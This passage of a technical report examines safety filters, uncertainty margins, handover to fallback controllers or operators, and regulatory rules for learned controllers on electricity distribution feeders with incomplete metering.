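With voltage limits of 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., h is the distance to the nearer limit:

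h(V) = 0.05 − |V − 1|

Here L = 1, so the estimate has to stay at least e away from both limits:

| Largest possible error (p.u.) | Estimates the filter can accept (p.u.) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 only |
| More than 0.05 | None |

The two-street feeder belongs in the last row because its best estimate is 1.00 p.u. and the true value is 0.06 away. A better filter would not help here. If the filter has only the estimate and the bound, a smaller margin would accept some states that are over the limit.

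Even with a good voltmeter, whose error is at most 0.01 p.u., the battery can no longer sell 0.1 MW at noon. The voltage is already 1.045 p.u. without the battery, so if the meter reads correctly, the battery has to charge at 0.1 MW to bring the reading down to 1.04 p.u. and leave room for the possible error.

The safety filter's margin has to cover the largest possible error in the state estimate. State estimators usually report a standard error instead, which the true error exceeds about a third of the time if it is normally distributed. In distribution networks, a bound that always holds may be hard to obtain because load profiles go out of date.

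Prediction makes the margin larger still. van Wijk and colleagues show that an initial error δ can grow within a time τ to as much as

δ · e^((L_f + L_g ū)τ)

where L_f and L_g measure how sensitively the system's motion depends on its state, and ū is the strongest action of the backup controller. If the sum in the exponent is 0.5 per second and the filter looks two seconds ahead, the margin is 2.7 times the initial error. An error of 0.01 p.u. then needs a margin of 0.027 p.u., which leaves less than half of the voltage band. Looking further ahead allows the system to move further from the region where the backup controller can hold it, but it also raises the margin. The paper itself warns that this general bound can be impractical, and derives tighter ones for linear systems.

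In one of its simulations, a spacecraft has to keep its rotation below a maximum speed. The spacecraft exceeded the limit with a filter that treated the estimate as exact, but not with the filter that included margins. In another simulation, of the moving mass described earlier, the researchers simplified the filter by leaving out some correction terms, so the filter they tested is not quite the one in the proof.

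### Estimating only what the limit depends on

A filter may not need the whole state. On the two-street feeder, the voltage at the near bus depends only on the streets' total power, which the head meter measures. A filter can therefore protect the near bus without information on how the power divides between them.

Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, develop this idea for linear systems. For each limit, the barrier condition reduces to

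z + Du + b ≥ 0

where D and b are known and z is a single number that combines several parts of the state. The filter only has to estimate z. If the estimate ẑ is too low, the filter is merely too cautious. It becomes unsafe only if ẑ is too high, so the margin ρ has to cover errors in that direction alone:

ẑ + Du + b ≥ ρ

If ẑ exceeds z by at most ρ, the original condition holds as well.

What z contains depends partly on how the designer tunes the filter, so tuning can make the missing information matter less. In one example, an aircraft's sensors cannot determine its full motion, and the filter must keep its sideslip, the angle between its nose and its direction of travel, within 0.25 degrees. The unfiltered commands would have produced about 1.45 degrees. With one tuning, z included the hidden part of the motion, so the filter needed a small estimator. The estimator's error took about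 half a second to halve, and no estimator of this type could have been faster. With another tuning, z did not include the hidden part, and the filter could calculate z directly from the sensor readings. Both versions kept the sideslip within the limit.

The method works only if any hidden motion that affects the limit dies out by itself, as it did in the aircraft. The split of power between the two streets does not die out, so the method does not protect the far bus. The proof also assumes an exact model, noise-free sensors and a known bound on the initial error.

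### When the error has no bound

With normally distributed noise, a safety filter may be able to limit the probability of a violation, but it cannot rule one out. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) combines a barrier function with a Kalman filter, a standard estimator for linear systems with such noise.

They choose an error size γ that the estimate will exceed at some point during the period with a probability of at most σ, and add a margin for errors up to γ. The true state can then become unsafe only if the estimate enters the margin or the error exceeds γ. Therefore

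P(true state becomes unsafe) ≤ P(estimate enters the margin) + σ

For the first term on the right, when the safety condition is strict enough to offset the noise, they derive a bound of the form

1 − (h₀/M) · qᵀ

where h₀ is the initial value of the barrier function after subtracting the margin, M is the largest value it can have, T is the number of steps, and q depends on the noise and the tuning. Suppose the system starts at the safest point, so h₀ = M, and q is 0.999. Over the 96 quarter-hours of a day, the bound is about 9%. Over a year it is practically 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The real risk may be much lower, but a grid operator who wants a guarantee for a year would need q to be extremely close to one.

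In 100 simulated runs of a simple linear system, a controller without a filter never stayed safe. With a barrier filter that allowed for estimation error but not for the effect of noise on the next step, it stayed safe in 5 runs. With the full method it stayed safe in 76, the same as with an earlier method, and stricter tuning raised this to 99. For a safe region with curved boundaries, the full method took about 0.05 seconds to compute, compared with about 3 seconds or more for the earlier one. In a second simulation, of an inverted pendulum, the share of safe runs was always above the calculated guarantee.

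Van Wijk and colleagues, Mousavi and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues do not test their methods on an energy system. The methods could in principle apply to a grid, but the feeder would have to meet their assumptions, and its operator would need an error bound or a noise model that holds for unmetered streets.

### Looking an hour ahead in a microgrid

To keep the battery from running out at 19:30, the filter needed to work backwards from the end of the evening and calculate the minimum charge for each hour. The battery is allowed to be empty at 20:00, but it needs at least 0.2 MWh at 19:00 and at least 0.4 MWh at both 18:00 and 17:00. A filter that enforced these minimums would have refused the sale at 17:00. Reachability analysis does the same calculation for whole sets of states.

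*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) applies a safety filter to a microgrid, a small network that can run without the main grid. The microgrid is a single household with a solar panel, two batteries and a grid connection. A learned policy decides every minute how much to charge, discharge, buy and sell. The safety requirement is that the household can always supply itself for an hour if it loses its grid connection.

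The filter starts at the end of that hour, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable, and goes back in 60 steps of one minute. If S(t) is the set of acceptable charges at minute t, then

S(t−1) = {x within the battery limits : some permitted u gives Ax + Bu in S(t)}

where x contains the charge of both batteries, u contains their power, and A and B describe losses and efficiency. The permitted u must also balance the household's forecast demand and solar output, for which the filter uses the cautious end of the forecast range.

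Suppose the household draws 2 kW and there is no sun. The batteries must never fall below 0.68 kWh in total, and they lose 2% of the energy when discharging. To last an hour, they need at least 2.72 kWh at the start, ignoring self-discharge. If the policy proposes an action that would leave less than 2.72 kWh, the filter replaces it with the closest action that leaves enough.

Eichelbeck and colleagues used measured demand and solar output, and report results for 50 simulated days:

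| Controller | Largest shortfall below the required charge (kWh) | Cost, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained and run with the full filter | 0.00000006 | 100% |
| Same policy, run without the one-hour check | 0.40 | 99% |
| Policy trained with a penalty instead of the one-hour check | 0.67 | 93% |

The tiny shortfall in the first row comes from rounding in the optimisation software. Training with the penalty alone did not prevent violations, even after the policy's reward had stopped improving. Training with the filter reduced violations somewhat even after the filter was turned off, but only keeping it on prevented them. The slowest check took 0.23 seconds, well within the one-minute interval.

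The policy with the guarantee cost about 7% more than the policy that broke the rule. Most of that difference comes from the policies themselves rather than the one-hour check, since switching off the check lowered the guaranteed policy's cost by only 1%.

This is direct evidence from an energy system, but one with few of the usual difficulties. The model covers only real power and ignores line losses and the power flow equations, so the filter cannot check voltage limits. The researchers made the forecasts by smoothing the measured data and adding noise within known bounds. They counted violations against the calculated set of safe charge levels, and do not report disconnecting the simulated household to see whether it lasted the hour. They also assume that the equipment is large enough for the requirement to be met.

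The filter also receives the exact charge of each battery, which real battery electronics only estimate. The two batteries hold about 13 kWh together, so a 5% error would be 0.65 kWh, almost as much as the worst shortfall of the policy without the one-hour check. As with voltage, the remedy is for the filter to require a margin, here 0.65 kWh more than the calculation gives. This margin is practical for a household because the missing information is a single quantity with a plausible bound.

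### The gatekeeper proposal

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has promoted a more ambitious form of the same idea in its programme Safeguarded AI. A "gatekeeper" would combine a mathematical model of the system, a precise definition of safety, and a proof that a controller's actions meet that definition in the model. AI would help write the model and search for the proof. A much simpler program could then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

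ARIA has funded energy projects under this programme, including SAGEflex and SAINTES. GradMAP, the training method described earlier, came from SAGEflex. It relies on penalties during training rather than on proofs.

A gatekeeper for a distribution network would need the same information as the simpler filters. Its model could include a range for each cable's resistance and for the output of each unmetered street, but wider ranges leave fewer actions that can be proved safe. Narrower ranges make a proof easier, but the proof would not apply when the real values fall outside them.

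## When should control pass to a fallback or a person, and what do the rules require?

A safety filter works as long as the real feeder stays within the ranges in the filter's model. The feeder can leave those ranges when residents add solar panels, cables age, or a switch ends up in a position that nobody recorded. The learned controller and its filter may then both be wrong, and a fallback or a person has to take over. The handover requires a signal that the controller is no longer reliable, a substitute that performs better in those conditions, and enough time to transfer control.

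### Signals of unfamiliar conditions

One signal for handing over control is disagreement among models. Developers train several neural networks on the same task from different random starting points. Where training data were plentiful, the networks learn roughly the same answer. Where data were scarce, training doesn't push them to agree, so the spread of their answers is a rough measure of how unfamiliar the situation is. The spread doesn't reveal errors that the networks share, such as those from a simulator they were all trained in. If the simulated cable has 20% too little resistance, all the networks will underestimate the voltage rise at its far end.

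An anomaly score compares the current readings with past ones. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z holds the current readings, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of past readings. With a single meter, D is the number of standard deviations between the reading and the mean. An anomaly score like this is useful only if dangerous conditions produce unusual readings. If the noon flow at the substation is usually 1.0 MW with a standard deviation of 0.15 MW, a reading of 1.3 MW has a score of 2. The score is the same whether each street exports 0.65 MW, which is safe, or the far street exports 0.9 MW and the near street 0.4 MW, which breaks the voltage limit.

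Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a band around an estimate. Suppose a crew installs a temporary voltmeter at the far end of the feeder for 99 days and records each noon how far the estimated voltage was from the measured one. The 95th smallest of the 99 errors is 0.006 p.u. On day 100, the true voltage has a probability of at least 95% of being within 0.006 p.u. of the estimate, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The controller could hand over whenever the estimate is above 1.044 p.u., since the band then extends above 1.05 p.u.

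This requires no network model or normal distribution, only exchangeability, which means that the new day could have come anywhere in the sequence of past days. That assumption fails when households on the far street install more panels. It may also fail when a new controller takes over, because its actions change the voltages.

The 95% is also an average over all kinds of days. If four days in five are cloudy, a band that is right on every cloudy day but on only three quarters of the sunny ones still meets the target, even though the sunny days are the ones with high voltage. A band that misses at most once in a thousand noons needs at least 999 past errors, or more than two and a half years of measurements.

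*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops the exchangeability assumption by widening the band after each miss. The target miss rate α changes at each step by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches α whatever the data do. But the update needs the true value after every prediction. Once the crew has taken the temporary voltmeter away, nobody knows whether the last band missed.

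### Disagreement as a trigger

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested a handover of this kind in simulation. The larger of the two test networks is a low-voltage feeder with 907 buses, where the controller sets 102 generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks and a transformer. Each episode covers one day in hourly steps.

Several critics each predict a whole distribution of future rewards for the proposed action, instead of just the average. The method then separates two kinds of uncertainty. The spread within each critic's distribution measures chance, such as passing clouds. The distance between the critics' distributions measures lack of knowledge:

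EU = (1/B) Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

P_b is one of B predicted distributions, P* is their average, and W₂ measures how far apart two distributions are. If two critics both predict a mean cost of $100 with a standard deviation of $20, EU is zero. If one predicts a mean of $60 and the other $140, with the same standard deviation, each is $40 from the average and EU is 40², or 1,600.

To test this as an alarm, Zhang mixed ordinary days with unusual ones, including load surges, solar dropouts, noisy or falsified readings, and demand data from London households. The results compare disagreement with standard anomaly scores:

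| Alarm | Chance that an unusual day scores higher than an ordinary one | Error rate at the 95% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, 11 critics | 98.6% | 5.8% |
| Disagreement, 5 critics | 97.9% | 7.8% |
| Density of past readings | 97.7% | 5.9% |
| Distance to nearest past readings | 97.6% | 6.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.7% | 8.4% |

The paper does not define the last column precisely. For the best version, it means either that the alarm catches 95% of unusual days and wrongly flags 5.8% of ordinary ones, or that it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary days and misses 5.8% of unusual ones. The practical difference is small, because both error rates are between 5 and 6% in either case.

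At those rates, if one day in a hundred is unusual, roughly six in seven of the alarms operators receive would be false. Over 1,000 days, the alarm would catch nine or ten of the 10 unusual days but also flag about 57 of the 990 ordinary ones.

Disagreement is barely better than a simple density score at detecting unusual days, but it is better at identifying which of those days are harmful. Its rank correlation with the extra cost of constraint violations was 0.46, against 0.04 to 0.11 for the other scores. Its correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while those of the other scores were slightly negative. An unusually mild, sunny day gets a high anomaly score even if the controller handles it well.

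### Handing over three days in four

When disagreement exceeds a threshold, Zhang's method hands control to a conventional optimiser that solves a simplified optimal power flow for the current hour. The threshold comes from a calibration set of situations in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference policy. If missing 10% of such situations is acceptable, the threshold is the disagreement score that 90% of them exceed. The method is similar to conformal prediction and, like it, assumes that future bad situations will resemble those in the calibration set.

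| Miss tolerance | Test days with a handover | Excess violation cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The handover removes most of the excess cost, but the fallback then controls the system on most of the test days. The paper doesn't report how many of the handovers were unnecessary. A utility might reasonably ask why it shouldn't run the optimiser all the time, since an offline optimiser used as a reference broke no limits on any evaluated day. A neural network responds almost at once, but that speed matters less here because each step is an hour long.

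The test also assumes that the controller receives the voltage and angle at every bus and that the optimiser has the network model it needs. Although the paper lists ageing cables among the important anomalies, none of the test scenarios changes a cable's resistance or a switch's position. If either changed, the fallback would use the wrong model too.

On the smaller network, disagreement among the critics generally rose as simulated attackers took more steps to refine their false readings. The attackers tried to make the critics predict bad outcomes. An attacker who also tried to keep the critics in agreement would be a harder test.

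### Hidden states can look familiar

Missing meters cause a problem that disagreement among critics cannot detect. On the two-street feeder, suppose the training data contain many afternoons on which the head meter reads zero, with the far street exporting on half of them and importing on the other half. Lowering the voltage costs nothing when the far street exports and incurs a $20 penalty when it imports. With enough data, every critic learns that the action yields $0 half the time and −$20 the other half. Because the critics agree, EU is zero, even though the action breaks a limit half the time.

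The critics can't distinguish the hidden street's state from random chance. The spread within each distribution does reveal the danger, so a handover rule for a poorly metered network should use that spread as well. A controller that tracks the set of possible states has a more direct signal, because it can hand over as soon as no action is safe in all of them.

Gradual changes, such as the new panels and electric cars on the two streets, are harder to detect. As long as the head meter still reads zero, no score calculated from the readings can change, whether it measures disagreement, distance or density. Detecting the problem would require a new measurement.

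### Choosing the fallback

A fallback that uses the same data and network model as the learned controller will often fail when the controller does. Droop control is less likely to do so because it doesn't depend on a communication link or an accurate load profile, but it can't correct a voltage that no inverter measures.

The handover must also happen while the fallback can still succeed. In the winter-evening example, the battery is already empty if the fallback takes over at 19:30. It needed to take over at 17:00, when the voltage was still acceptable. A handover triggered by the present voltage therefore comes too late for any fallback that depends on stored energy.

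Whether the fallback can be a person also depends on how much time there is. Suppose the battery's feeder is at 1.045 p.u. when a cloud clears and the voltage starts to rise by 0.015 p.u. a minute, crossing the limit after 20 seconds. An operator would have to notice the alarm, find the feeder, work out the cause and send a command in that time, so the fallback has to be automatic. A line with a 15-minute emergency rating leaves time for a person to reroute power. It makes sense for an automatic fallback to hold the system first and for a person to then decide what to do next.

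### A human who is software

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (July 2026) uses a software module that imitates a human operator, and only during training, so it isn't evidence on human intervention.

Before each action, the module runs a power flow calculation to predict the result. If any voltage would leave the band from 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., the module corrects the action, first by trying both positions of a capacitor bank near the violation. If that isn't enough, it adjusts a battery's reactive power by the predicted violation divided by the voltage's sensitivity to that battery, then does the same for real power. The policy learns from both the rejected and the corrected action, with a lower reward for the rejected one.

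After training, the researchers switched the module off and ran each policy for 50 simulated days on a 13-bus feeder:

| Policy | Voltages outside limits | Largest deviation from nominal (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL (PPO) | 2.82% | 0.075 |
| Standard RL (soft actor-critic) | 0.49% | 0.058 |
| Constrained RL | 0.41% | 0.061 |
| RL with simpler rule-based corrections | 0.36% | 0.057 |
| Constrained RL with the simulated operator | 0% | 0.049 |

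The corrections clearly improved training on this feeder, but 50 days without a violation is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations on about 6% of days. The worst voltage came within about 0.001 p.u. of the limit, so a meter error of 0.2% could hide a real violation.

The result is weak evidence about how people would perform in the same role, because the module is in effect a safety filter that the policy learns from. It doesn't tire, responds immediately and calculates with the simulator's own network model. The policy also receives the voltage at every bus, although the paper gives sparse measurement as a reason for using RL.

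### Time, workload and trust

Grid organisations often present AI as a way to help busy operators. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of power system engineers, lists data overload and growing cognitive load among the problems that machine learning might ease. ERCOT expects real-time recommendations to let its operators make faster, better-informed decisions.

However, handover signals add work for operators, who start to ignore alarms after enough false ones. Suppose one operator supervises 100 feeders, each with an alarm that wrongly flags 5.8% of ordinary cases. If the software scores each feeder once a day, the operator gets about six false alarms a day. If it scores them every 15 minutes at the same error rate, the operator gets more than 550 a day, or about one every two and a half minutes. Under EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, an average of less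 than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, while one every two minutes is likely to be over-demanding.

Reliable automation causes the opposite problem. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges, and gave some of them an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, because they had stopped checking the gauges. Professional operators are better trained than students, but FirstEnergy's operators also took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

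A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a similar trade-off. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed. The harm was greatest when the automation moved from presenting information to selecting actions. In a grid, that would mean moving from an advisory tool that displays the risk on each feeder to a controller that operates the transformer. The experiments come from aviation, process control and similar laboratory tasks, so the size of the effect in a grid control room is uncertain.

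Regular practice may help. A utility could have operators run a feeder manually for a few hours each month, and add simulated faults to the display to test whether anyone notices. This would reduce the savings expected from the learned controller.

### Can a person correct what nobody measured?

Human oversight is limited because a person cannot do better than the controller from the same incomplete data alone. On the two-street feeder, for example, an operator who reads zero at the head meter has no safe transformer setting to choose either.

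People help when they have information the controller lacks, and they may also have more options. They can learn more by phoning a substation, sending a crew or looking out of the window. On the day of the 2003 blackout, a MISO analyst got the state estimator working again by accounting for an Indiana line outage that was missing from the model. An operator with the authority to disconnect the far street can end the voltage violation without knowing whether the voltage is too high or too low, though this causes a local outage.

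In the same blackout, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed a phone call from AEP when nothing on the local screens confirmed it. An independent source of information is useful only if operators trust it enough to act when it contradicts the display.

A utility that relies on human oversight should be able to name the information or action that the person has and the controller lacks, and show that there is time to use it. If the utility can cite only the person's "judgement", the oversight probably adds little when information is incomplete, though it may still catch crude errors, such as a command to charge a battery that is out for maintenance.

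### Two field deployments

The best-known example of a learned controller with a designed handover comes from data centre cooling. In 2016, a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings to staff at Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use.

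DeepMind's system discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with enough certainty. It checked the rest against limits that the operators had set, and the local control system checked them again before carrying them out. If the link failed or an operator wanted to take over, control passed to the conventional rules that had run the plant before. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings. By DeepMind's own figures, cooling energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

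DeepMind and Google later ran live experiments with the equipment maker Trane at two commercial buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report savings of about 9% and 13% in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. The main difficulties they list include satisfying constraints and evaluating a policy from past data.

Cooling is a fairly easy test because operators have many sensors, temperatures change over minutes, and the old rules were adequate on their own. A distribution feeder has few sensors, and its voltage can change in seconds. The choice of fallback, a system that had already run the plant for years, still carries over.

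The closest example on a power grid is in Jiangsu, in eastern China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software in the provincial grid company's control centre. The software exchanges data with the energy management system every five minutes and proposes settings that keep voltages within limits and reduce losses without overloading lines. Its reinforcement learning agents calculate an action in under a second and are kept up to date by periodic retraining.

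The evidence in that paper comes from numerical studies on real snapshots of the grid, which are a stronger test than synthetic data. The studies used a network model to calculate the quality of the agent's proposals. They did not compare the number of violations on the physical grid with and without the agent. The deployment also provides little evidence about operating with missing information, because a transmission control centre has redundant measurements that a street-level network lacks.

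### Binding rules

The *EU AI Act*, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closest to regulating learned controllers directly. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, with some exceptions for minor tasks. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, and design for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on it, override it and stop it. Utilities that use such a system must assign oversight to competent people and monitor its operation.

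It is unclear which grid software this covers. The Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property, which could include a voltage controller. But a recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitoring. A learned safety filter fits that description well, while a learned policy that dispatches batteries for profit may not, even though the policy is more likely than the filter to cause a violation.

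The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a utility has to check the amended text for the date that applies to its system. Systems already on the market before that date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

NERC, the North American reliability corporation, writes standards for the bulk power system that become mandatory in the United States once the federal regulator approves them. Its cybersecurity standards, called CIP, mostly predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, as a February 2026 post on Energy Central points out. They still apply to the computers on which AI runs. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells compliance services, describes a gap that lets a vendor update a model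 and change the recommendations operators receive without changing anything in the configuration record that CIP-010 requires. For a learned controller, such an update would also invalidate earlier tests.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations gives advice but imposes no requirements. A dedicated standard is not imminent. The August draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists AI tools among the main subjects for the next three years. Of the nine projects NERC plans to finish before changing its procedures, one concerns cloud services and another large computing loads, but none concerns AI. The new procedures should be fully in place in the second half of 2027.

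State authorities can act on their own. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### Advice and voluntary standards

The most specific advice on handover is in joint guidance that nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing.

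They advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and be cautious even when a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

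The agencies want operators to know the expected rates of false and missed alarms, and to compare the false alarm rate with how often real events occur. They warn that false alarms add to operators' workload and that reliance on AI erodes manual skills. They also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against data from other sensors, such as separate voltage readings, which would give them the independent information they need to oversee the system.

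However, the guidance leaves operators with the difficult task of choosing numerical thresholds for returning control to a non-AI system. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator maintenance, where a wrong prediction wastes a spare part. The guidance is explicitly voluntary.

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, does give numbers. It defines four safety integrity levels by how often a safety function may fail dangerously:

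| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The 342-year test calculated earlier would only just bring a continuously operating controller to level 2. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies more on prescribed development methods than on test hours, and those methods depend on engineers being able to specify and review what the program does. The 2010 edition lists using AI for fault correction as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. The standard is binding only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

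A practical way to meet such a target is to assign the safety function to a relay or another simple device instead of the learned controller. If the device meets level 2 and the controller pushes the system to a limit once a year, the device fails to act once every 100 to 1,000 years. If the controller triggers the device ten times a year, it fails once every 10 to 100 years, and the low-demand column no longer applies. The rate at which a learned controller triggers its protection is therefore a measure of safety, even if the protection has worked every time.

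### Do any of the rules cover missing measurements?

Some binding rules cover what operators can observe, whatever software they use. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to ensure that the system's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires a procedure for judging the quality of real-time data, and a monitor that tells operators when their alarm software has failed, a warning FirstEnergy's operators did not have in 2003. In Europe, the 2017 regulation on system operation requires each transmission operator to monitor an "observability area", which includes relevant parts of neighbouring and distribution networks.

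These duties apply to transmission operators, who already have the most meters. They do not require a distribution company to measure the voltage at the end of a street before letting a learned controller adjust that voltage.

The *AI Act* requires utilities that control the input data of a high-risk system to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that readings from one bus in ten are not sufficient for a controller that affects all ten. But the Act does not define sufficiency for a control system, and even perfectly representative data can leave two states indistinguishable, as on the two-street feeder. CISA and ASD's ACSC treat data quality mainly as a matter of training data and sensor faults.

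None of these texts requires a learned controller to be safe in every state consistent with its measurements, or requires a utility to state which violations its meters could not detect. A controller could comply with all of them and still hold an unmetered bus at 1.06 p.u.
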